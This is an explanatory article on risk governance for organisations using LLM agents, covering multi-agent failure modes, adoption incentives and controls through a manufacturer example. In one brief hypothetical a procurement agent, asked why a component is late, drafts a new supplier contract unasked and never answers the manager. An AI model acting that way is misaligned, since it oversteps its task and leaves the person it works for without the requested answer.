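# Risk governance for organisations that adopt LLM agents

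## What is a multi-agent system inside an organisation?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Organisations use LLMs to draft, summarise and answer questions, and now also to carry out whole tasks, such as processing an invoice, resolving a customer's query or changing a program's code. An LLM that carries out whole tasks, together with the software around it, is an LLM agent. The organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for it is the deploying organisation. Risk governance is the part of management that identifies what could go wrong and decides what the agent may do, how much risk the organisation will accept, and who is responsible for the outcome.

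Most work on agent safety deals with one agent at a time, but two reports from Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, deal with several. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers systems whose agents operate across organisational boundaries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources supported the first report and commissioned the second. The 2025 report concentrates on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, because Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues thought that most organisational risk came from models that were too limited rather than too capable. Their judgement applied to the models of mid-2025, and they advised readers to watch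 for changes.

### Agents and workflows

An LLM agent consists of a model and two kinds of software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness and the scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a next step, the harness turns that plan into an action (a database query, an email, a click), and the model uses the result to plan again. The harness can also pause the loop at set points until a person approves the next action. The agent has more autonomy when there are fewer of these points. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services.

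"Plan" and "observe" are shorthand here. In both reports, an agent "plans" when it produces output that would count as planning if a person had written it. Calling this planning doesn't imply anything about what happens inside the model.

An LLM workflow also combines models with tools, but its designer fixes the order of the steps in advance. For example, a workflow that processes a new employee's paperwork might extract the name, start date and salary from the signed contract, check their format and write them to the personnel system, always in that order. An agent with the same job might find the start date missing, search the manager's correspondence for it, and write to the manager if the search finds nothing, although nobody specified that sequence beforehand. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise defines workflows as systems that follow predefined code paths and agents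 as systems in which a model directs its own process and tool use.

Everyday usage is looser. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that people define "agent" in many different ways and assume that everyone else shares their definition. Some of Anthropic's own customers apply the word to fixed workflows. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to what a firm has bought, and a risk manager does better to check whether the system has the loop. The distinction matters because a designer can list every step a workflow may take, but nobody can list everything an agent with broad tools might do. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to consider whether a workflow would be enough for the task. Workflows still carry risk, because an early mistake passes to later steps in a fixed chain too.

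### How separate agents become one system

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, at least one of which can affect what another does or knows. The influence can pass through any channel, including a folder that one agent writes to and another reads, so the agents do not need to exchange messages. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context.

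Reid and colleagues give the example of hiring, which involves human resources (HR), IT and finance. Suppose HR deploys an agent that processes new employees and enters them in the personnel system. Some months later, IT deploys one that creates accounts and access rights whenever a new record appears there. Finance then deploys an agent that reads the same record and sets up the salary. Each department automated and tested its own work and had little reason to think about the others. The IT agent now grants people access, and the finance agent pays them, based on what the HR agent wrote. The organisation has had a multi-agent system since the IT agent went live, quite possibly without anyone deciding to build one.

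Firms could next let such agents communicate directly, and they have a reason to do so because their departments depend on one another. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the second report, predicts that an organisation's agents "will almost certainly interact", by instruction or by accident. For whole departments, this is still a forecast. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in mid-2026, they had not yet seen a firm deliberately connect agents across several business functions.

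### Four arrangements and six failure modes

The ways agents can fail together depend partly on which agents communicate with each other, how the work and goals are divided, and how long each agent runs. Reid and colleagues use these features to describe four typical arrangements and expect most real systems to resemble at least one.

The simplest arrangement is a single agent that handles a task from start to finish, such as a travel assistant that plans and books a trip. It is on the list because every larger system inherits the faults of its agents.

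In an orchestrator arrangement, a central agent (the orchestrator) splits a task, gives the parts to specialised delegates and assembles their results. A company might use this arrangement to answer a question that needs data from several databases. The delegates generally cannot see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, they all work from that bad division.

In a collaborative swarm, agents with different specialities work on one shared problem and message each other frequently, without a central coordinator. For example, several agents might diagnose a major operational fault together.

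In a distributed task force, each agent has a lasting job and its own objective. The agents communicate less often, and they may have to find out which other agents exist. The HR, IT and finance agents are an example of this type.

The 2025 report then names six failure modes (specific ways a system can fail). The table below lists them with the exposure ratings from Gradient Institute (2025), the institute's own edition of the report.

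| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Single agent | Orchestrator | Swarm | Task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads because others accept it as valid input | High | High | High | High |
| Communication failure | A message loses or changes its meaning between agents | – | High | High | High |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs | – | High | High | High |
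| Conformity bias | Agents adopt each other's views without checking them | – | Some | High | High |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do | – | Some | High | High |
| Mixed motives | Agents that each pursue their own objective produce a poor result for the organisation | – | Some | Some | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgement and are not based on measured failure rates. The single agent is rated for passing on errors even though it has no other agent to pass them to, presumably because it can carry an early mistake through its own later steps. The last column should worry an organisation that automates department by department, because the arrangement that arises without a plan is the only one with high exposure to all six failure modes.

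Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical manufacturer that uses four agents to run its supply chain. A forecasting agent predicts demand from market data and sales reports. A procurement agent orders raw materials to match the forecast. A production agent schedules the factory, using the forecast and confirmation that materials are on their way. A logistics agent books lorries and warehouse space for the factory's planned output. The system most resembles a task force because each agent has a lasting function of its own, although the work flows mostly in one direction. The other three agents depend, directly or through another agent, on the demand forecast, which only the forecasting agent produces.

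### Who governs the agents

The manufacturer sets the objectives and permissions of all four of its agents, and it can inspect or stop any of them. This is single-organisation governance, which the two reports call a "governed environment" and "singular governance". Reid and colleagues treat a model vendor and the firm that buys from it as jointly deploying one agent, so a manufacturer that buys its model is still in single-organisation governance.

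Agents may also act for different principals, a principal being the person or body on whose authority an agent acts. Several organisations may place their agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, an arrangement known as federated governance. For example, a firm's procurement agent may negotiate with a supplier's agent under a standing contract. Each firm controls its own side and relies on the agreement and the shared infrastructure for everything else. An open environment, such as the public web, has no common rules, so the safest course for an agent's owner is to assume that any counterparty may be hostile.

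Reid and colleagues' own warning about customers and suppliers shows that an organisation can enter one of these wider settings without choosing to, although they describe entry as a choice. Suppose the manufacturer's procurement agent emails orders to a supplier's sales desk, and the supplier replaces the clerk at that desk with an agent. The address and the format of the orders stay the same, and the manufacturer has changed nothing. But the manufacturer's system now includes an agent that it did not configure and cannot inspect. The same thing happens to a public help desk when a customer sends an AI browser to it instead of typing the question. An organisation cannot rely on requiring such agents to declare themselves, because an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for people.

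The HR, IT and finance agents may not be under single-organisation governance, because the 2026 report allows "organisation" to mean any unit with governing authority, including a division or team, and lists agents that work across business units among its federated cases. This reading would also explain why the two reports place mixed motives differently. The earlier report treats them as a failure mode within a single organisation, while the later one introduces them only when several organisations take part. Departments with separate budgets and targets can behave much like separate organisations. A firm can test its own case by checking whether anyone has the authority to change or halt all three agents. If nobody does, its single-organisation governance is only formal.

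### From failure mode to decision

A risk is a failure mode considered together with its likelihood and the severity of its consequences. For example, the procurement agent might order materials based on a wrong forecast. This failure mode is a small risk if the agent can spend only a few thousand dollars and a large one if it can commit millions.

ISO 31000, the risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, separates the work into steps. Identification asks what could happen and produces a list of failure modes. Analysis asks what one can measure about their likelihood and impact. Evaluation asks whether the organisation can accept the risk or has to treat it. (People who build AI use "evaluation" for something else, namely the testing of a model's performance, and the two meanings are easy to confuse in a meeting between engineers and risk staff.)

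Reid and colleagues' 2025 report covers risk identification and analysis but not evaluation, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the particular use and the organisation's appetite for risk. Its analysis concentrates on likelihood and leaves severity to the reader for much the same reason. The 2026 report adds a range of controls without prescribing any of them, and both reports leave the decision to deploy to the organisation.

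A control is a measure that prevents a failure, limits its damage, checks other measures or supplies what they depend on. Reid and colleagues distinguish four kinds, and each has a natural place at the manufacturer:

- Prevention controls act before the failure. The firm could require the forecasting agent to pass on its result in fixed fields, with the unit and the plausible range stated. This is a structured handoff, a handoff being the passing of a task or result from one agent to another.
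- Recovery controls act once the failure is under way. The firm could hold large orders for a day so that staff can still cancel them.
- Assurance controls check that the other controls work. Staff could feed in a deliberately absurd forecast and see whether anyone cancels the order during the hold.
- Foundational controls supply what the rest need, such as a log that links every order to the forecast behind it.

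Under single-organisation governance, the firm can put all of these in place itself. If the supplier's agent joins the system, the firm can still hold its own orders but needs the supplier's agreement to inspect the supplier's log.

### Why safe agents need not make a safe system

Tiberio Caetano, Gradient Institute's chief scientist, summarised the central claim of both reports for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

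One reason is that a test of a single agent shows only how it handles inputs like those in the test. Suppose the manufacturer tests its procurement agent on several years of forecasts by human planners, and the agent orders sensibly every time. Once the forecasting agent takes over from the planners, the forecasts may be unlike those in the test, because a model can make mistakes that no planner would have made. The forecasting agent may have passed its own test, with an average error well within the limit. But neither test shows what the procurement agent does with the rare forecast that is badly wrong.

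A system can also fail when no agent in it has made a mistake. Suppose the forecasting agent adds 10 per cent to expected demand as a precaution, the procurement agent adds 10 per cent to the forecast it receives, and the production agent adds 10 per cent to the volume of materials on order. Each margin is reasonable by itself, but together they multiply expected demand by about 1.33 (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1), so the factory prepares to make a third more than anyone expects to sell. An auditor who examined the agents one by one would miss the fault, because it lies in the handoffs between them, which do not show whether the number already includes a margin. If the handoffs had a field for this, and each agent applied its margin only where the field was empty, the excess would fall to 10 per cent with the same three models in place.

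Safe agents need not make a safe system, but this claim leaves room for systems that are safer than their parts. Reid and colleagues point out that several agents can correct individual errors by voting or by averaging their answers. The failures also need not be new. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources is inconsistent on this point. Its summary describes "an entirely new set of risks" in one passage, but says in another that none of the failure modes is entirely new and that agents make them faster, larger and harder for people to catch. The second description is easier to defend. Human departments also add safety margins on top of each other's, for example, but usually slowly enough for someone to notice the excess stock.

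The manufacturer therefore needs to test the four agents together, in the configuration in which they will run, as well as individually. This is a big job because four agents can form six pairs and ten can form forty-five, not counting longer chains. A model's output also varies from run to run, so a single trial without errors proves little about any of these combinations.

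## How do commercial incentives shape the adoption of agents?

Testing agents together takes time and money, and the department that would pay for the tests is often not the one that a failure would hurt most. How careful an organisation is therefore depends partly on how it divides the gains and losses from its agents among departments. The size of the gains also matters, because a small saving justifies only a small risk.

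### What firms hope for and what they get

Most firms want AI to lower costs or to let the same staff produce more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that about 80 per cent of organisations using AI pursue efficiency with it, based on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Raconteur, a business magazine, describes chief information officers as under pressure to raise productivity without adding staff. Smaller firms seem to be doing this already. In a survey by the trade publisher PYMNTS (*New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*), six in ten AI users said they produced more work without extra staff, and firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off.

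Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. Among McKinsey's respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said that their organisation was scaling agents (using them beyond experiments and pilots) in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations was almost unchanged at 22 per cent. No single function had a share above about 12 per cent. These figures imply that organisations scaling agents do so in about three functions on average, so many of them may already have agents in departments that depend on each other.

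The US Census Bureau uses a broader measure, the share of businesses that used any kind of AI in the previous two weeks, even a chatbot that drafts emails. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. The share has since risen. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a transcription of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.3 per cent for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6 per cent for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Each business counts once, whatever its size, so the overall share reveals little about large employers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a share of about 40 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees.

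This series cannot be extended back beyond November 2025, because until then the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". In October 2026 it changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" after an executive order. The first two results under the new wording, 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, are close to the last result under the old wording. A larger worry is who answers, since the response rate for the Bureau's detailed AI questions is around 10 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

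Earnings have not risen with adoption so far. In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as in 2025. There is also little sign that the effect grew at firms that already had one, since the share of respondents who attributed 5 per cent or more of earnings to AI and called its value significant has stayed at about 6 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate the returns. However, the figures are respondents' own estimates and cover all AI use, not just agents.

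In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Individual departments and workers report more savings. About four in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey whose organisations use AI in supply-chain management said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10 per cent or less. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) describes a Census survey of US workers in which 61 per cent of those who had used AI in the previous week estimated that it saved them at least an hour. Another 10 per cent said it saved them no time, and 3 per cent said they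 lost time.

### Why faster work need not mean more output

Software development offers the best evidence on where the gains go, because its records cover each stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their output. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more software releases. The number of new apps rose across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

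Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with this elasticity, output is (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *x* is the amount of code and *h* is the amount of human review, equally weighted and both starting at 1. If *x* rises to 2.8 while *h* stays at 1, output rises by only 24 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by at most 26 per cent.

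For a deploying organisation, the study is limited because it leaves out most software that firms write for internal use and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect of unattended agents on releases, because these agents cannot release software themselves. The 30 per cent therefore comes from the earlier tools. Other kinds of work may also have less severe bottlenecks than software.

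If the pattern does hold elsewhere, managers who have paid for agents and see little extra output will find that human review is limiting output. Demirer suggests moving staff and money to the late stages, but managers will be tempted to cut review instead, because that is cheaper and shows results sooner. Cutting it removes the people who would have caught the agents' errors.

Firms also overestimate how many people they can do without. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 per cent reported that it had. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing an AI voice bot that, it said, had reduced the number of calls. The union said that calls were rising. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that the jobs had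 not been redundant. This is a single case, and the bank's error was in forecasting how much labour the bot would save; nobody showed that the bot had harmed customers. But it shows that pressure to correct such a forecast may come from the workers who stand to lose their jobs rather than from the managers who made it and stand to gain from the savings.

### A department keeps the savings and others share the damage

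Suppose the sales department of the manufacturer in the earlier example saves $200,000 a year in planners' time by running the forecasting agent. The agent also adds a 2 per cent chance each year of a badly wrong forecast that would cost the firm $15 million. Most of that loss would come from unusable materials and idle machinery, which the procurement and production departments pay for, and the sales department would bear $1 million.

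An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For the department, this is 2 per cent of $1 million, or $20,000 a year, so its expected net gain is $180,000 a year. For the firm, it is 2 per cent of $15 million, or $300,000 a year, so its expected net loss is $100,000 a year, even though the agent looks successful to the department running it.

The firm breaks even at a yearly probability of about 1.3 per cent (200,000 divided by 15 million), and the department breaks even at 20 per cent. At any probability between these two, the department gains from an agent that the firm would be better off without.

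The same split discourages precautions. Suppose that having a planner check the forecast daily would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance of failure from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The table compares the results.

| Yearly amount ($) | Department, no control | Firm, no control | Department, with control | Firm, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost of the control | 0 | 0 | −50,000 | −50,000 |
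| Expected loss | −20,000 | −300,000 | −5,000 | −75,000 |
| Net | 180,000 | −100,000 | 145,000 | 75,000 |

The control makes the agent worth having for the firm, which is $175,000 a year better off with the control in place. The department is $35,000 worse off, so it has a financial reason to leave the control out. Its staff don't need to be reckless to do this, because they may not know what a wrong forecast costs in procurement.

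Managers are slow to correct the mistake through experience. If the failure has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, a manager who stays in post for three years has a 94 per cent chance of never seeing it. The accounts show the savings every year but do not show the risk until the failure occurs.

The split is harder to see when agents interact, because one department can raise the risk of another's agent. In the hiring example, the HR agent was fairly harmless while a person in IT read each record before granting access. Once IT's own agent acted on the records, the same HR error could give the wrong person access to the firm's systems. HR had changed nothing, and IT probably counted only its own savings when it decided to use an agent.

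### Deadlines compete with testing

Everyone notices a late launch, but a skipped test may never be discovered. In the example, a month of extra testing before launch costs the department about $16,700 in delayed savings. Suppose the testing finds a fault, and fixing it cuts the yearly chance of failure from 2 to 1 per cent. The department's expected loss from failure then falls by only $10,000 a year, so a manager with a one-year savings target does better to launch on time. But the firm's expected loss from failure falls by $150,000 a year, which turns its overall expected loss on the agent into a gain of $50,000.

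Joint tests are the most vulnerable to this pressure. They need staff and test data from several departments, each with its own deadlines, and they tend to come last because all the agents must be built first. A project that is running late can drop them and still report that every agent passed its own test.

There is little direct evidence of how often commercial pressure leads firms to rush agents into use. Raconteur warns that enthusiasm may lead organisations to deploy too quickly, and cites a director at the research firm Gartner who thinks hype drives many early projects. A legal-advice article on Mondaq complains that many organisations deploy AI faster than they set rules for it. These are opinions from people who advise companies. They are consistent with the incentive to deploy quickly, but they don't measure how much testing firms skip.

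### Vendors add agents to everyday software

An organisation can also acquire an agent without any department asking for one. Reid and colleagues observed in their 2026 industry consultations that suppliers are building agent functions into ordinary productivity software, which makes them available to non-technical staff by default. Suppliers have good reason to do this because they gain when customers use a new feature and renew their subscriptions, and they usually bear little of the loss if the feature damages a customer's business.

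Small firms often get AI through software they already use. In a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its small-business programme, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 54 per cent of owners who use AI used features inside existing software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Only 18 per cent said they used agentic AI. Some of the 54 per cent may have agents without calling them that, since the survey's examples of built-in features also include QuickBooks AI Agents. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, around 74 per cent of owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. These graduates are not typical of all small businesses, and large companies are more likely to have such policies.

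But a policy may not help if the approval process starts only with a purchase or a new project, because agents can also arrive in an update to software that the firm already owns. These agents can then affect each other without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues note that productivity agents working for different people in one organisation may come into contact through shared documents, calendars or code.

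An organisation can close much of this gap by treating a newly active feature as a newly deployed agent. It can ask vendors for notice of such features and keep each one off until someone has reviewed it. However, staff will then wait longer for tools that are mostly harmless, and some will use personal accounts instead.

### Rivals make waiting look expensive

The incentives described so far create a conflict between a department's interests and its firm's. Competition can lead a whole firm to accept a bad risk, even when its managers count every loss correctly. Suppose two rival manufacturers are each considering the agent that loses $100,000 a year in expectation. A firm with the agent can deliver faster and takes $150,000 of yearly profit from a rival without it.

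If neither firm deploys, neither gains or loses. If only one does, it makes $50,000 ($150,000 minus $100,000) and the other loses $150,000. If both do, no customers move and each loses $100,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm is better off deploying regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had waited.

The result depends on how much profit moves between the firms. If only $50,000 moved, each firm would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. The flat earnings figures suggest that few firms have yet gained enough from AI to take much business from slower rivals, though an average across industries may hide a few markets where they have.

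However, managers act on what they believe about rivals, and much of what they hear exaggerates how quickly rivals are adopting agents. Raconteur cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that close to 75 per cent of businesses plan to deploy agents by the end of 2026. Businesses may not carry out these plans, and a firm that says it has agents may have only one pilot. In the survey of large companies behind the Mondaq article, 94 per cent of executives called AI strategically important, but only 7 per cent reported strong adoption across their whole organisation.

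A rival's decision to adopt is also weak evidence that adoption is worthwhile. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported by the trade publication TechInformed, compared firms' expectations of AI with what happened later. By late 2025 businesses predicted their use of AI quite accurately, but the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

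However, a firm that adopts agents late has had less time to learn which tasks suit them and how they fail. It can gain much of this experience from a small, reversible trial, which puts far less than $15 million at risk.

### What holds firms back

Other incentives favour caution, and in some firms they may be too strong. Reid and colleagues found that organisations give customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits, such as answering queries from an approved handbook. Reputation is one reason for caution, since a bad answer to a customer is more public than a bad internal forecast. Firms in regulated sectors such as financial services also have legal duties. This caution gives less protection inside the organisation, where interacting departments may cause serious damage that customers do not see at first.

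Risk and compliance staff can also refuse or delay approval. Reid and colleagues say that needing this approval slows institutions down, whereas consumers can approve their own use and startups accept more risk. The need for approval may partly explain why 55 per cent of executives in the Mondaq survey found it harder than expected to extend AI across the organisation, although the figure does not separate caution from technical problems. About one in five McKinsey respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

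Incentives may also lead risk officers to reject agents that would have been worth the risk. An officer who approves an agent that fails will have to explain the decision, but nobody asks about the savings a firm missed because an officer rejected an agent.

The process that an agent replaces also produces errors. Suppose the manufacturer's planners make small forecasting errors that cost other departments $120,000 a year, and the agent avoids them. Counting this saving turns the firm's expected loss of $100,000 into an expected gain of $20,000. A fair assessment compares the agent with the existing process, using that process's actual error record, which many firms would first have to compile. Rare failures can distort this comparison, because staff see the small errors every week and may never have seen a loss of $15 million.

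### Making the decision-maker bear the loss

The most direct remedy is to charge each department for the losses it is expected to cause others. In the example, the firm would charge the sales department $280,000 a year, which is 2 per cent of the $14 million loss that falls outside the department. The department's expected result becomes a loss of $100,000, the same as the firm's, so it has no financial reason to go ahead.

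The charge has to fall when the department reduces the risk. With the planner's daily check, it would be $70,000 (0.5 per cent of $14 million), and the department would gain $75,000. A flat charge would give the department no credit for the check and could stop a project that the check makes safe enough.

Such a charge is only as accurate as the risk estimate it is based on. The manufacturer's agent is worth having without the check if its chance of failure is 1 per cent, but not if it is 2 per cent. A department that wants its agent will argue for the lower figure, and there is usually no failure record to test that figure against, so someone outside the department should make the estimate. When failures arise between agents, it is also harder to decide whom to charge. One workable rule is to charge the department that creates a new connection for the risk the connection adds. IT would then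 pay for the extra damage that HR's errors can do once IT's agent acts on them.

Independent testing addresses the deadline problem because the testers have the authority to delay a launch and report to someone who is not responsible for its date. They need a firm-wide budget, since no department has reason to pay for tests of how its agent affects the others. Independent testers can become as overcautious as the risk officer, so the firm should also judge them on how quickly they finish and how many harmless launches they delay.

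Managers' targets can include failures as well as savings. But a failure with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year will rarely affect a manager's bonus during their time in the job. Targets work better if they include more frequent events, such as errors caught before they did damage, or faults that testers found and the department did not fix. Even then, penalising reported errors would discourage staff from reporting them. It is safer to reward prompt reports and repairs, and to penalise departments for errors that someone else discovered.

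The evidence that these remedies reduce agent failures is weak. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the firms with the largest returns from AI were more likely to set rules for when a person must check its output, and that they worked to limit more risks, including unauthorised or unintended actions. The Mondaq article also links stronger adoption with active oversight by the board. Neither source reports how often the firms' agents failed or shows that good governance caused the results. Successful firms may simply have more money to spend on governance, and McKinsey's group of top performers contained only 92 respondents.

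A firm could test the remedies by introducing them in some departments before others. It could then plant errors in the agents' inputs and compare how many each group of departments catches. Real failures would be too rare for this comparison, because ten agents, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious failure, would produce only one every five years on average.

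## How does one agent's error spread to other functions?

Three of the manufacturer's four agents plan from the forecasting agent's numbers, so one wrong forecast can reach purchasing, the factory and the warehouses before anyone notices. Reid and colleagues describe how such an error might cascade.

### From a misread chart to a booked fleet

The forecasting agent does the difficult parts of its job well, such as predicting seasonal trends and finding subtle patterns in demand. But it misreads a bar chart in a fourth-quarter sales report, taking "10.5K units" for "105K units", and forecasts demand of 105,000 units for an important product, which is 94,500 too many.

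The procurement agent calculates the raw materials needed for 105,000 units and places rush orders, for which suppliers charge extra. If materials cost $40 a unit, the firm has bought about $3.8 million worth of materials it does not need.

The production agent now has the forecast and a confirmation that the materials are coming, so it rearranges the factory's schedule, moves workers from other products and books overtime. The procurement agent ordered the materials using the same wrong forecast, so the confirmation only appears to be independent support for it.

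The logistics agent books a fleet of lorries and reserves warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice the unusual activity, the firm has committed millions of dollars, disrupted profitable products and signed transport contracts it cannot use.

Correcting the forecast before anyone acted on it would have taken a few seconds. After the rush orders are placed, it requires negotiating with suppliers, and once the factory has changed its schedule, orders for other products are late as well. The error gets harder to correct at each step, even though the number is still wrong by the same factor.

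### Where the first error comes from

Reid and colleagues trace such first errors to four features of language models. One is uneven capability, meaning that a model may do expert work on one task and fail at an easier, related one. A person who can interpret market indicators can almost certainly read a bar chart, so a manager who sees good market analysis from a model will assume that it can also read charts reliably.

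A small change in the wording, spelling or layout of an input can also change a model's answer. For example, "105,000", "105 000" and "105.000,00" all represent the same number, but an agent may read one correctly and misread another.

During a long task, the model's input fills up with earlier messages and results, and the agent may stop following an instruction it was given at the start. For example, an agent told to report in single units might switch to thousands after forty products.

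The last source is randomness. Software usually samples each word of a model's output from several likely candidates, so an agent can misread a report that it read correctly the day before.

The source of an error affects which precaution will work. Having the agent read the chart three times and taking the majority answer removes most random errors, but if the model consistently overlooks small decimal points, all three readings will be wrong.

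### Why the other agents accept it

An experienced buyer would query an order for ten times the usual quantity, but an LLM agent, according to Reid and colleagues, typically treats the number as a valid starting point for its own work. This may be partly because the procurement agent receives the figure of 105,000 without the chart behind it. Unless the firm has also given it past orders and an instruction to compare the figure with them, it has nothing to show that 105,000 is unusual. It therefore buys what the forecast requires, as instructed.

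*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. In one example, the later agents settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This is a single case, and agents sometimes correct each other, so uncritical acceptance is better understood as a tendency that designers can reduce.

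### Messages that lose their meaning

A failure can also begin with an agent that has its facts right. Agents can miscommunicate in several ways, and ambiguity is the easiest to overlook. In another hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a city's electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but not yet able to carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. When they do, the substation fails again.

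The other kinds could all occur at the manufacturer:

- Omission: the procurement agent confirms an order of steel but leaves out that half of it will arrive three weeks late. The production agent schedules a full run for Monday.
- Invented detail: the production agent asks for "the usual amount" of packaging. The logistics agent has no record of a usual amount, so it makes up a figure of 5,000 boxes and orders them.
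- Drift from the task: a manager asks the procurement agent why a component is late. The agent compares suppliers, finds a cheaper one and drafts a new contract, and the manager never gets an answer.

Staff who read the message logs afterwards may find nothing wrong, because an omitted sentence leaves no trace and an agent that has misunderstood a message can still write fluently.

### Wrong assumptions about other agents

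Agents can also fail together even when every message is accurate and clear. To coordinate, an agent has to allow for what the others know, want and will do, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Reid and colleagues illustrate its absence with a retailer whose sales agent correctly spots a craze for old games consoles and predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand. The inventory agent orders enough consoles to meet that demand, assuming prices will stay the same. At the same time, the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent to profit from the craze, so customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

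Each agent needed information about how the other was about to act on the forecast. The retailer could have run the pricing agent first and passed its planned price to the inventory agent. Checking the forecast would not have helped, because it was right.

### How reliability falls along a chain

Small error rates add up when agents work in a chain. In a chain of five agents, each may get 98 per cent of its tasks right. If errors are independent (a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely) and any mistake spoils the result, the whole chain succeeds 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90.4 per cent, and fails on about one task in ten.

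If a check on each stage's output catches and corrects half the errors, the error rate per stage drops from 2 to 1 per cent, and the chain succeeds 0.99⁵ of the time, or about 95.1 per cent. This assumes the final output is checked too. With checks only at the four handoffs between agents, the figure is 94.1 per cent. In general, if each of *n* stages has error rate *e* and a check that catches and corrects a share *c* of errors, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

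A single check at the end that corrected half of all failed runs would do just as well, at 95.2 per cent. The advantage of the earlier checks is their timing. At the manufacturer, a check on the forecast comes before the firm has spent anything, while a check after the logistics agent has finished comes too late to stop the purchases.

Among other things, the calculation leaves out that errors are often correlated, which can help or hurt. If all five stages failed on exactly the same tasks, the chain would succeed 98 per cent of the time. But if a check fails on the same inputs as the agent it is checking, it catches none of the agent's errors, and success falls back to 90.4 per cent. This can happen when both use the same model and so have the same weaknesses.

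This analysis also leaves out false alarms. If each of the five checks also stops 5 per cent of correct results, about 23 per cent of flawless runs will stop at least once. Staff who have to release all these runs may soon release every stopped run without reviewing it.

Finally, the calculation counts every failure equally, whether a forecast is 3 per cent too high or ten times too high. A check that catches only half of all errors can be much more useful than the calculation implies if that half includes the largest ones.

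### What researchers found in failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on why teams of agents fail. It covers seven open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and the use of everyday apps. Human experts first read about 150 traces (complete records of a run), which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, then built a list of failure modes from what they saw instead of starting from a theory.

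Even experts found the failures difficult to classify. On a first attempt, three annotators reached an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.88 after they rewrote the definitions several times. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 language model apply the definitions, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. A model labelled most of the 1,642 traces in the final dataset.

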